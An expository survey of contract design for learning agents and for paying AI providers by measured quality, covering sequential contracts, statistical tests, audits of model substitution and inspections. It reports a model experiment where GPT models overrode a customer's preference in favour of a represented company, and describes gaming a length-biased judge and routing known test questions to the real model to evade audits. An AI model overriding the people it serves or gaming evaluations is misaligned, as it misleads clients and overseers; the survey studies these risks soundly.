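Their example has two steps. In each, the agent can make an effort, which costs him 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal. If there were only one step and she paid p for success, the agent would make the effort if 0.9p − 0.8 ≥ 0.1p, so she would have to pay 1. On average, he would net 0.1 and she would earn 0.9 · (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. If she paid nothing, he would make no effort and she would earn about 0.16 on average.

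### Threats about later pay

We can solve the two-step problem by starting with the last step. The principal does best to pay 1 for success in the second step, whether the first succeeded or failed. The agent therefore expects 0.1 from the second step either way. Since this payoff gives him no extra reason to work in the first step, she has to pay 1 for success there too. Over both steps, she earns 1 and he earns 0.2. This is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each side's plan is best from every state onwards, including unlikely ones.

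The principal can earn more if she can commit in advance to paying nothing in the second step when the first one fails. An agent who fails the first step then also loses the 0.1 he would have earned later, so a payment of 0.9 is enough in the first step. She earns about 1.06 in total, and his payoff falls to 0.1. (Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04 because they leave out the chance that the second step succeeds by luck after the first fails.) The best plan for a principal who can commit like this is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

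Even when the agent works, the first step fails one time in ten. The principal then earns 0.5 by offering 1 but only 0.16 by carrying out her threat, so the agent has no reason to believe the threat unless something binds her to it. Ivanov and colleagues use the subgame-perfect equilibrium for this reason, and because agents who are still learning make mistakes, and punishing them with such threats would leave both sides worse off.

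Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, show that a principal who can commit may need contracts that depend on the whole history, not just the current state. If success and failure in the example led to the same second state, a contract that depended only on the state could not treat them differently, and she would earn 1 again. Finding the best commitment that depends only on the current state is also NP-hard, even approximately.

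Bollini and colleagues prove that when contracts depend on the history, the principal needs to remember only one number about the past, the payoff she has promised the agent for the remaining steps. This makes the contracts easier to compute, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the example, she promises 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure. Using these promises instead of histories, a polynomial-time algorithm finds contracts that earn her at least the optimum but leave the agent small gains from disobeying. A second algorithm removes those gains at little cost to the principal, much as giving the agent a small stake in her earnings does for a single contract.

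### Alternating between the two players

Without commitment, the principal can work backwards from the last step. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this takes polynomial time. In each state, the method solves the usual linear program for every action, with the agent's future payoffs added to the payments. The method needs the full table of states and probabilities, which is rarely available for a large task.

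Ivanov and colleagues propose an algorithm that can also learn from experience. It starts from arbitrary contracts, such as paying nothing, and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the principal's contracts fixed and find the agent's best policy. This policy has to cover every contract she might offer in the current state, assuming that she keeps to her present contracts later.
2. Hold the agent's policy fixed and find the principal's best contracts.

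Each step of the method is an ordinary Markov decision process with one decision-maker. If the project in the example ends when its first step fails, the method converges in two iterations. In the first iteration, the agent expects no later pay, so the principal offers 1 for success in each step. In the second, the agent knows that success in the first step will bring him another 0.1 later, so the principal lowers the first payment to 0.9.

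The same reasoning bounds the number of iterations. Contracts at the last step don't depend on estimates of future value, so they are correct after one iteration. The agent then values the last step correctly, so the contracts one step earlier are correct after the next iteration, and so on back to the first step. If the steps are numbered from 0 to T, the algorithm reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 iterations.

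If the task has no last step, the algorithm can keep repeating the same offers without settling on a contract. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two states in which the principal first offers the agent 1.25 to leave one of them. Because he expects to collect this payment in later rounds, the state becomes more attractive to him, and she would now have to pay 1.65 to make him leave. That is more than his leaving is worth to her, so she withdraws the offer and the cycle begins again.

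If the principal can see the agent's actions and starts by paying nothing, one iteration is enough. She then pays the agent exactly what he loses by doing what she wants, so his payoff from every state is the same as it would be without her, and he has no reason to change his plans. She also gains nothing from commitment in this case.

### Learning the values from experience

Ivanov and colleagues run the algorithm without a table by using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run payoff from each action. The agent's network estimates V(a), the long-run payoff he expects from action a, excluding the immediate payment. The principal's network estimates how much she can earn by inducing each action. The linear program for a single contract again gives the cheapest contract for an action, with V(a) in place of minus the cost.

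The researchers tested the method on ten-stage projects, each a branching tree with 1,023 states. As in the earlier example, effort raised the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9, but its cost and the value of success varied at random from state to state. During training, the principal could use the agent's estimated values. The researchers then tested her contracts on an agent who always chose his exact best response. In three trees, with five training runs each, she earned within 1–2% of the equilibrium payoff, although she recommended the right action in only about 90% of states. Her mistakes were probably in states that rarely occur or where the choice matters little.

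The principal could not count on a result this good, because a cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent and even a tiny error can change his choice. Ivanov and colleagues suggest guarding against this with small extra payments, which they call nudging. If each of the agent's estimated values is wrong by at most E, the comparison between two actions is wrong by at most 2E, so the principal pays enough extra to make the recommended action better for him by 2E. With E = 0.04 in the one-step example, she pays 1.1 for success instead of 1, which raises her expected cost by 0.09.

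Their bound on this cost assumes that every action makes some outcome more likely than any other action does. Having at least as many outcomes as actions does not guarantee this, although they state that it does. Suppose the web designer can choose only the passable job, the careful job or a method whose outcome probabilities lie halfway between theirs. There are three actions and three possible outcomes, but no outcome is more likely under the halfway method than under both of the others.

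### The Coin Game

The same approach can be used to make several agents cooperate. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. If an outside principal pays each player 1 when both cooperate, neither gains by defecting alone. But a player who expects the other to defect will still defect. The principal can remove this incentive to defect by also promising 2 to anyone who cooperates alone. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does. The extra promise costs her nothing as long as both cooperate.

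Ivanov and colleagues applied this idea to the Coin Game, a standard test of cooperation between learning agents. A red and a blue player collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. A coin is worth 1 to a player of the same colour and 0.2 to the other player, so the total is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, which selfish players do not do. The principal recommends moves, pays players for following them, and tries to maximize the players' total reward while paying as little as possible.

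After training the principal, the researchers fixed her policy and trained new players from scratch. The new players followed her recommendations in 80–90% of states and reached nearly the highest possible total reward, and she paid them just over 30% of it. Giving each player a constant share of the total reward worked much less well for the same spending, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

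In the first attempt on a smaller 3 × 3 grid, the new players found policies 5–10% more profitable than the recommended ones, and the total reward fell short of the optimum. During training, the principal had allowed for only two kinds of player, those who always follow recommendations and those who always ignore them. Adding 10% of the total reward to the payments solved the problem. With the same increase, the constant-share scheme still fell short.

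These experiments reveal little about hidden effort, because the principal in the Coin Game sees every move. They were also small, and each run took up to an hour on a desktop computer. Some later work differs more in the question it studies than in its scale. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains a principal and several agents together, aiming for fair linear contracts. An October 2026 study of agents with mistaken beliefs, described below, uses only five states.

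The players can also make contracts with each other. In Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell's *Get It in Writing* (2022), one player proposes a rule for transferring rewards between them, and the others accept or reject it before play begins. If the range of possible contracts is rich enough and everyone sees the whole state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest total reward. The contracts need no outside money, but players may have to pay one another, which limited liability would forbid. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the experiments relied on payment conditions that the researchers wrote by hand, so the players had only one number to settle. The constant-share scheme in the Coin Game adapts this idea loosely, so its poor result does not show how well the original method would do there.

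### Bonuses from a fixed budget

A navigation app may have a fixed budget for coupons that encourage drivers to try little-used roads. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal like this, who sees the agent's actions and attaches bonuses to some of them. The bonuses she promises cannot total more than her budget, but spending within that limit does not lower her payoff.

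In their example, the agent's favourite route earns him 8 and the principal 2. Another route earns him 7 and her 3.5, so a budget of 1 is enough to make him switch. A third earns him 6 and her 5, but getting him to choose it would take a budget of 2.

The problem is NP-hard in general because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. Suppose chance leads the agent to one of many junctions, and the bonus and the benefit it would bring the principal differ from one junction to the next. The principal then has to choose the best set of bonuses that fits her budget.

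Ben-Porat and colleagues give fast algorithms for two kinds of task. If the states form a tree, the principal can earn as much as the best plan within her budget by overspending slightly, for instance by 1%. An efficient bonus only compensates the agent for what he gives up, so his payoff from each branch stays the same. The algorithm can therefore handle each branch separately and then divide the budget among them. If the task involves no randomness, a different algorithm comes as close to the optimum as desired, again by slightly exceeding the budget.

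### Learning in an unknown environment

Wu and colleagues also consider a principal who has to learn the probabilities over T episodes. A new agent arrives in each episode, knows the environment well and best-responds to her contracts. The principal can base payment only on the state that follows an action, but she sees the action afterwards. For example, a platform may pay creators according to how their videos perform and later look at what the creators made.

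The principal learns much faster when she sees the agent's action than in the earlier problems, where she saw only outcomes. For tasks with one step, her regret over T episodes grows like T^(2/3) under some conditions, or about 10,000 for a million episodes if we ignore constants. For each action, she must already know a contract that induces it. She uses these contracts to try every action, including poor ones, because the cheapest contract for a good action depends on what the alternatives would produce.

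If the principal knows the agent's costs, regret falls to order √T, or about 1,000 when T is one million. She can then learn about a poor action without paying the agent to take it many times. She adjusts a contract until the agent is about to switch between that action and a better one, then uses the payments at that point to infer how the two actions' outcome probabilities differ.

With known costs, the √T rate extends to tasks with many steps. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Wu and colleagues learn each step separately, changing its payments while keeping later payments fixed, instead of treating every policy as a separate option. They offer two ways to compute the contracts. One needs less data but has no fast algorithm. The other is fast, but its regret bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It is not known whether a single method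 can avoid both problems.

### Agents who misjudge the environment

All these models assume that the agent knows how likely his actions are to lead to each outcome. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The principal knows the true probabilities, but the agent acts on his own beliefs about them, which may be wrong. She still minimizes her true expected payment, and the only change to her linear program is that the incentive constraints use the agent's beliefs.

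In the one-step example, effort really raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. The cheapest contract for inducing it depends on what the agent believes:

| Agent's belief about the chance of success | Payment for success | Principal's payoff | Agent's real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

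The principal has to pay more to an agent who underestimates how much his effort helps, and that agent ends up better off. An agent who overestimates it works for less and loses money on average. Limited liability does not prevent this loss because it only rules out negative payments, and the agent's effort can still cost him more than he is paid.

With more possible outcomes, the principal can exploit the agent's mistakes more directly by promising large payments for results that the agent wrongly thinks are likely. This seems to have happened in Yılmaz and colleagues' simulations, which used randomly generated tasks with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent's beliefs were wrong, the principal promised more but paid less and earned more than when the beliefs were right.

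The principal may not know what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues give her a list of 300 possible sets of beliefs, one of which is the agent's. In each episode she picks a set at random according to its current probability, offers the contracts that would be best if the agent held those beliefs, and updates the probabilities after seeing his actions. She learns nothing about his beliefs from what happens after each action, because that depends only on the true outcome probabilities.

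Over 200 episodes of three steps each, the principal identified the agent's beliefs. With only one step per episode she sometimes failed to, because some states and actions rarely came up. When the true beliefs were missing from her list of candidates, she did not settle on one answer, and even small errors could be expensive. The method has no theoretical guarantee yet, and it requires the principal to know the agent's costs and see his actions.

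### Progress reports within one project

In some projects, the principal gets nothing until the end but learns something along the way. Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, ask what this information is worth to her. In their example, a teacher gives a student a programming task that is worth 5 to her if it succeeds. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a mid-term presentation, after which success is certain. A student who makes no early effort always fails the presentation. After failing, the student has a 10% chance of success, which a late effort costing 2 raises to 80%.

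If the teacher pays only for final success, she must pay at least 2.22 to induce early effort, and she earns 2.53. The payment must be this high partly because an idle student may still get lucky and collect it. If she instead pays 2 for passing the presentation and nothing later, she earns 2.75. She can also stop the project if the student fails the presentation. A payment of 2 for final success is then enough, and she earns 2.70. This is 0.05 less than when she pays for the presentation, because stopping gives up the lucky successes that could follow a failed one.

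Zhang and Fang find that payments at the halfway point help only if the halfway state reveals something about the agent's earlier action. If the state depends only on luck, these payments don't help the principal, but the option to stop the project there still can, because she can avoid continuing when the promised payments would make her lose money. If each final result can come from only one halfway state, the result already reveals that state, and neither halfway payments nor the option to stop helps.

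An agent may also have to decide when to stop. In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* (2026), a firm hires an agent to survey investments one at a time, and each survey costs him something. He stops when he thinks another is not worthwhile, then hands over the best combination he has found that meets the firm's requirements, such as diversification. The paper shows when the firm can compute the best linear contract or come close to it.

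The principal can also run out of money partway through a task. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) requires her to promise only payments she can cover with the budget she has left. This is stricter than requiring the budget to balance on average, because paying for an early run of successes can leave her too little to motivate the next worker.

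## Paying AI providers by measured quality

A client who buys text or code from an AI company is in much the same position as the website owner. She usually pays a fixed rate and sees only the answer, while the company decides which model produces it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the provider can save money at her expense. It can run a smaller model than the one it advertises, a quantized version (which stores the model's numbers less precisely and needs less memory), or a cheaper model for some of the requests. A poor answer is weak evidence of such a switch, because even the best model sometimes gives one. A flat subscription doesn't help either, because the provider then saves money by lowering quality (*Teaming Up with AI*, 2026).

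The best evidence of such substitution concerns unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model access points at three resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers with the typical patterns of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprint tests are probabilistic and cannot establish intent, and the three resellers may not represent the rest of the market. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) audited seven commercial relays, which pass requests on to a model's developer, to check whether they applied the customer's setting for reasoning effort. The audit could not certify six of the relays for at least one model. Some appeared to reduce the effort customers had paid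 for, and others to increase it for customers who had asked for little, which raises the bill when customers pay by the token.

### From a test to a contract

The client can check quality by running tests on the code she receives or by asking a human or an AI judge for a score. A *hypothesis test* is a rule for deciding between two explanations of such a score, here that the promised model produced the answer or that a cheaper one did. We say that an answer passes if the test attributes it to the promised model. A *true positive* is a pass when the provider ran the promised model, and a *false positive* is a pass when it ran the cheaper one. TP and FP are the probabilities of a pass in these two cases. (Audits such as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) use the labels the other way round, so that a positive is a provider caught substituting.)

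The test becomes a contract if the client pays B for a pass and nothing otherwise. If the promised model costs Δ more to run, the smallest payment that makes the provider use it follows as it did for an agent who either works or shirks:

B = Δ/(TP − FP).

The client may want to minimize B, the budget she has to set aside, or her expected payment, B · TP. These aims can require different tests. Suppose the cheaper model gives poor, good and excellent answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the promised model gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and costs $1 more.

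| Answers that pass | TP | FP | Payment for a pass | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and excellent | 0.8 | 0.5 | $3.33 | $2.67 |
| Excellent only | 0.3 | 0.1 | $5.00 | $1.50 |

A contract that minimizes the budget pays for every score that the promised model makes more likely, while one that minimizes the expected payment pays only for the score with the highest likelihood ratio, as in the earlier two-action problem.

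### Delegating the training of a model

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) established this correspondence for a client who hires a firm to train a classifier. For example, a hospital might want a program to decide which patients to admit. The firm secretly chooses how much training data to pay for, and the client measures the classifier's accuracy on cases she has kept back. Under a flat fee, the firm uses the smallest dataset.

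If the firm chooses between a small and a large dataset, the lowest budget that induces it to choose the large one is the cost difference divided by the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of measured accuracy. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it equals the largest TP − FP that any test can achieve. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test that achieves it. Every contract here is a test multiplied by a budget, so finding the best contract is the same problem as finding the best test.

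The correspondence also shows how much a larger test set reduces the budget the client needs. Suppose extra data costs the firm $1,000 and raises the classifier's true accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the client checks a single case, TP − FP is 0.05 and she needs a budget of $20,000. With 100 cases she needs about $2,000, and with 1,000 cases about $1,040, which is only slightly more than the data costs.

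With more than two dataset sizes, the contract with the lowest budget may include partial payments. A linear program can still find this contract, but finding the best contract that pays either the whole budget or nothing is NP-hard. In tests on recorded learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the amount of data, paying the whole budget above an accuracy threshold was optimal in more than 85% of cases.

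The client usually has to estimate the learning curve from a small pilot dataset. When Saig and colleagues' simulated clients underestimated the accuracy that more data would bring, they lost a little accuracy. But when they overestimated it even slightly, the firm switched to the smallest dataset, because reaching the threshold was no longer worth the effort. A client should therefore forecast cautiously.

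### When the provider's costs are unknown

A client can learn from benchmarks how well different models score, but she rarely knows what they cost to run. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) assume she knows only an upper bound b on the cost difference between the model she wants and the cheapest alternative. Her contract has to work for all costs within this bound.

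The provider may have several cheaper models, so a test now has one false positive rate FPₖ for each cheaper model k. Saig and colleagues define two measures of how badly a test performs against the cheaper model that passes most often:

- the sum of errors, R = maxₖ FPₖ + (1 − TP);
- the ratio of false to true positives, ρ = maxₖ FPₖ/TP.

R* and ρ* are the smallest values any test can achieve. By the theorem, the lowest budget is b/(1 − R*) and the lowest expected payment is b/(1 − ρ*).

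To prove it, we start with the hardest case, in which all the cheaper models cost nothing and the promised one costs b. Any contract can be written as its highest payment B multiplied by a test, if we allow the test to give partial passes for scores that earn less than B. The provider prefers the promised model to every alternative if B(TP − FPₖ) ≥ b for all k. The smallest sufficient budget for a given test is therefore

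B = b/(TP − maxₖ FPₖ) = b/(1 − R),

and the client minimizes it by choosing the test with the smallest R. Her expected payment is B · TP. Dividing the numerator and denominator by TP turns this into b/(1 − ρ), which is lowest for the test with the smallest ρ.

A contract that works in the hardest case also works in all the others, because the provider saves less by switching to a cheaper model if that model costs more than zero or the promised model costs less than b. The client has to allow for the hardest case, so a contract that works in every case cannot cost less than the cheapest one that works in the hardest case.

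The client may still need a much larger budget if she doesn't know the costs. If the promised model costs at least *a* more than every alternative, she needs at most *b*/*a* times the budget she would need if she knew the costs, and this factor can't be improved in general. The factor is large when one of the alternatives costs almost as much as the promised model.

The 2024 experiments used models that are now mainly of historical interest. The provider could run Llama 2 with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and the client wanted the largest. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Saig and colleagues estimated running costs from electricity use and considered contracts under which pay never falls as the score rises. The table gives their results in dollars per million tokens.

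| Client's aim | Expected payment, costs known | Highest payment, costs known | Expected payment, costs unknown | Highest payment, costs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payment | 4.19 | 10.6 | 4.82 | 12.2 |
| Lowest budget | 4.73 | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.63 |

Not knowing the costs raised the lowest expected payment by 15%. Saig and colleagues report that the lowest budget rose by 1.7%, but their figures of 6.16 and 6.63 imply 7.6%. The contracts with the lowest expected payment pay only for the highest scores, which may put off a risk-averse provider. The contracts with the lowest budget pay nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most and extra for the best.

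In a second experiment, CodeLlama models wrote programs that either passed or failed a set of tests. The easier of two benchmarks needed the more expensive contract because the payment depends on how far the large model outperforms the small ones, and that gap was narrower there.

### An illustration with current models

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Suppose that on projects like these, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds 41.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds 21% of the time. A client wants Fable, and a project costs the provider $12 with Fable and $2 with Opus. All these figures are assumptions for the sake of the example. About the costs, the client knows only that the difference is at most $10. She should pay

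10/(0.413 − 0.21) ≈ $49

for a success and nothing for a failure. Her expected payment is then about $20 if the provider runs Fable and about $10 if it runs Opus, so the provider has nothing to gain from switching. With only two outcomes, the same contract has the lowest budget and the lowest expected payment.

The payment is sensitive to the success rates. If Opus really succeeded on 25% of this client's projects, running Fable would bring the provider only 0.163 · 49 ≈ $8 more in expected pay. That is less than the extra $10 Fable costs to run, so the provider would switch to Opus. The client would have to raise the payment from $49 to about $61 to prevent this. Benchmark scores may not carry over to her own projects, so she would need to add a margin to the calculated payment.

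### Clients who can leave at any time

Like the cooperating principals described earlier, a client can reduce her expected payment by judging several projects together. If she pays about $158 when two projects both succeed and nothing otherwise, her expected payment is about $27, compared with $41 for two separate contracts.

Such calculations assume that both sides know the number of projects, but customers can usually cancel an AI service whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can remove the provider's incentive to use the model that succeeds more often. Suppose the client pays $49 per success and stops as soon as one project succeeds. The provider collects $49 once, whichever model it runs. Reaching the first success costs it an average of 12/0.413 ≈ $29 with Fable and 2/0.21 ≈ $10 with Opus, so it prefers Opus however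 high the payment is. The paper finds the same problem in benchmark data for two older models. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus 4.1 cost more than three times as much.

Paying only for unbroken success has the opposite weakness. Under this rule, the client pays when she leaves, and only if every project so far has succeeded. If she always stays until the first failure, she never pays, so the provider has no reason to run the better model.

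Velasevic and colleagues look for the contract with the lowest budget that works for every stopping rule the client might use. It is again a scaled statistical test, but this test updates the likelihood ratio after every result. It is built from *e-values*, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Some e-values remain valid whenever the observer decides to stop, unlike ordinary tests. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) had found a related result for hidden information, where a seller knows whether its product works. The contracts under which nobody can profit from selling an ineffective product are exactly the e-values, up to scaling.

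### Deciding when to check further

Measuring quality can cost more than producing the answer. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives the best linear contract for an agent that secretly chooses both its model and its token budget, but the paper's main model assumes that checking is free. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) instead give the client a free, rough check and an optional second one that she pays for. An adaptive contract states in advance which results of the rough check lead to the second one, and what she pays the agent in each case.

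Checking can cost the client as much as she might gain. In one of their examples, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The rough check reveals nothing about quality, and the second check costs 1 and reveals it fully. To get good work, the client has to pay 1 for the second check and 1 to the provider, so she earns nothing even though the work creates a surplus of 1.

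She could promise to check only one time in a hundred and pay 100 if the check finds good work. The provider would still expect to receive 1 on average, and the client would earn 0.99. Checking even less often, for an even larger payment, would earn her slightly more, so there is no best contract of this kind. No realistic provider would accept such terms, and Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that rule them out. Under the first, the client cannot commit to a probability of checking, and under the second, a check can only reduce the payment. Under the second restriction, if she checks with probability p, she must promise at least 1/p to make good work worthwhile. She then earns at most 2 − 1/p − p, which is never above zero, so random checks do not help in this example. In some other cases they help even under these restrictions.

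The best contract without random checks takes polynomial time to compute if the provider has a fixed number of models. It also takes polynomial time if the client wants the most expensive model and the two checks are independent, as when she tests two random batches of work. She then needs to pay for only one combination of results. In general, finding a contract that guarantees any constant fraction of her best payoff is NP-hard. The proof uses cases in which checking after any one rough result reveals only some of the provider's shortcuts. The client has to find a small set of rough results whose checks together reveal every shortcut, which is equivalent to a known hard problem on networks.

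Saig and colleagues tested the idea on question answering, with three older OpenAI models available to the provider. The rough check measured whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and in the second, a human compared the answer with a reference answer. The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. It sent short answers to the human judge and paid $0.47 if they were better than the reference. This led the provider to use GPT-4o, the most expensive model, and earned the client 14% more than the best contract that did not adapt. The result assumes that an answer better than the reference is worth $2 to the client.

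For programming tasks, the client could run two tests first and eight more if she wished. When tests were cheap, the best contract had her run the extra eight after two passes. At higher prices, it had her run them after two failures, and at still higher prices, not at all. Adaptive contracts can hurt providers, because a precise second check lets the client pay little more than the cost of the work. They can also help providers, because the check can make an expensive model worth buying when it otherwise would not be.

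### Checking which model ran

The client may also be able to check the provider's action directly, but this is difficult from the text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantized version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model is running, but the provider has to install it.

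More recent audits do better in some cases. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all answers together, so the method corrects for this shift before counting unusual answers. It flagged no more than 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest access points. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 test settings, using 200 requests. In one setting it never detected an older version of the same model. It also needs the claimed model's weights, which most leading companies do not publish.

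A client can use such an audit in a contract by paying a bonus B unless the audit flags the provider. In those 13 settings, substituting 10% of the answers then lowers the provider's expected bonus by at least (0.69 − 0.069)B ≈ 0.62B. A bonus of about 1.6 times what the provider would save by substituting is therefore enough to deter it.

The audit of reasoning effort by Zhang, Zhang and Liu does not need access to the model's weights. It sends the same problem twice in random order, once with the effort the customer paid for and once with a lower effort. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, so seven wins in a row for the higher effort would have a probability below 1%. The audit certifies the relay only when such evidence is strong enough. In a controlled trial, all honest relays passed, as did 3.7% of those that had reduced the effort.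 Failing does not prove a relay dishonest, and the method could certify only 20 of 27 models even in principle. A relay that reduced the highest setting to the second highest could also pass, because its answers could still be better than those at the low setting.

Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, study how a principal should combine payment with inspection of this kind. She asks for a particular action, promises a payment for success and may inspect at a cost. Inspection can only lead her to withhold the payment, which again rules out rare checks with enormous rewards. In their example, success is worth 1, and the agent can:

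- do nothing, which succeeds with probability 0.1;
- make a moderate effort, which costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.5;
- make a full effort, which costs 0.35 and always succeeds.

Checking whether the agent made a full effort costs 0.1. Without inspection, the principal has to pay 0.5 for success and earns 0.5. If she always inspects, she only has to cover the agent's cost and earns 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55.

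The principal does better still by inspecting occasionally. If she pays 0.375 and inspects one time in three, each of the agent's three actions earns him 0.025. By the tie-breaking convention he then chooses full effort, and she earns about 0.592. The scheme that Ezra and colleagues give, with a payment of 0.35 and a 3/7 chance of inspection, doesn't quite work, because the agent earns 0.02 by idling and nothing by making a full effort.

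The same approach would help the client who wants Fable. Suppose secure hardware lets her verify the model for $5 per project. If she verifies every project, she can pay just enough to cover the provider's cost of $12, for a total of $17 instead of about $20. If she verifies a random two thirds of projects and pays about $29 for a success, the provider no longer profits from using Opus, and her total falls to about $15.40. She could save more by verifying only successful projects, since the provider isn't paid for failures.

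When the agent has many possible actions, the difficulty of computing the best random inspections depends on what it costs to inspect several actions at once. Ezra and colleagues can compute them efficiently if these costs are submodular, as when one monitoring program covers several activities. For the broader class of XOS costs, any algorithm may need exponentially many queries. Fallah and Jordan's *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) considers random inspections that reveal only part of what the agent did.

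### When the provider can game the score

The theorem for unknown costs still applies when the judge is inaccurate, as long as the client knows how often each model passes. Suppose the judge of the freelance projects makes random mistakes, rejecting 10% of successes and accepting 10% of failures. Fable then passes 43% of the time and Opus 26.8%. The difference between their pass rates shrinks by a fifth, so the payment for a pass has to rise from $49 to about $62, but the contract still works.

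A judge with a systematic bias is a bigger problem, because the provider can exploit it. Saig and colleagues note in their paper on adaptive contracts that if pay depends on the length of an answer, the provider can tune a cheap model to write longer ones. The client did not include this action in her calculation. If the provider tunes Opus so that the judge accepts 30% of its projects, a $49 payment makes running Fable worth only about $5.60 more, so the provider will run the tuned Opus.

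A client who knows about the trick can treat the tuned model as one more alternative in the theorem, which raises the necessary payment to about $88. If the tuned model passes as often as Fable, TP − FP is zero and no payment based on this judge can work, so the client needs a different check. Saig and colleagues think length is much easier to game than tests of whether code runs correctly, human judgment, or forecasts that later events confirm.

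## Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

People who argue for paying AI agents by results treat them like the freelance web designer. Dütting and colleagues' 2026 introduction gives the example of an AI agent that creates a brand's marketing campaign. A per-token or subscription fee is the same whether or not the campaign works, whereas a share of the profit gives both sides a reason to want it to work. *Teaming Up with AI* reports that some large providers already promote such pricing. Amazon's 2026 guidance, for instance, suggests paying a recruitment agent one amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each successful hire.

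The argument has four premises:

- The agent maximizes its payment minus its cost.
- The results that determine the payment capture what the principal wants.
- The principal can list the agent's actions and their costs.
- She can commit to a payment rule and verify the results.

### The provider and the model

The word "agent" can refer to the company that provides an AI system or to the model itself. The company earns the revenue and pays for the computing, so the first premise fits it about as well as it fits any firm. The model doesn't receive money or pay for computing. Its behavior depends on its training and instructions.

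*Teaming Up with AI* acknowledges that it partly conflates models with their providers. It argues that models are likely to make the same trade-off between revenue and cost as their providers, either by design or because they absorb the provider's goals in training. Its main evidence is a decline in the performance of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set the default effort level to the middle of the range.

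This is evidence about the company, which made both changes, more than about the model. It doesn't establish a profit motive, since the changes made the product faster as well as cheaper to run. Less thinking saves money for a provider that charges a flat subscription but reduces revenue for one that charges by the token.

A client who pays a provider can use contracts even if the model is indifferent to money, because the provider chooses which model to run and how. The model's own behaviour matters more when one AI agent delegates work to another. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) propose analysing this kind of delegation with the same theory. If one company runs both agents, there may be no separate provider to pay.

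### How language models respond to payoffs

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to shop for a customer while also representing a company with its own values. When the agent represented OpenAI and the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy, the models consistently overrode the customer's preference. In another case, the agent represented Shell and the customer wanted an electric car. The choice then varied with the model, its settings and who would see its explanation. The models acted on values that did not come from the customer, but the experiment did not test payment, so it could not show whether a bonus would have changed their choices.

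A later study, *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a table. Promising payment in the prompt for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. Some tasks left little room for improvement. For example, every model added the numbers correctly every time. But the models counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time on average, so easy tasks don't fully explain the lack of an effect.

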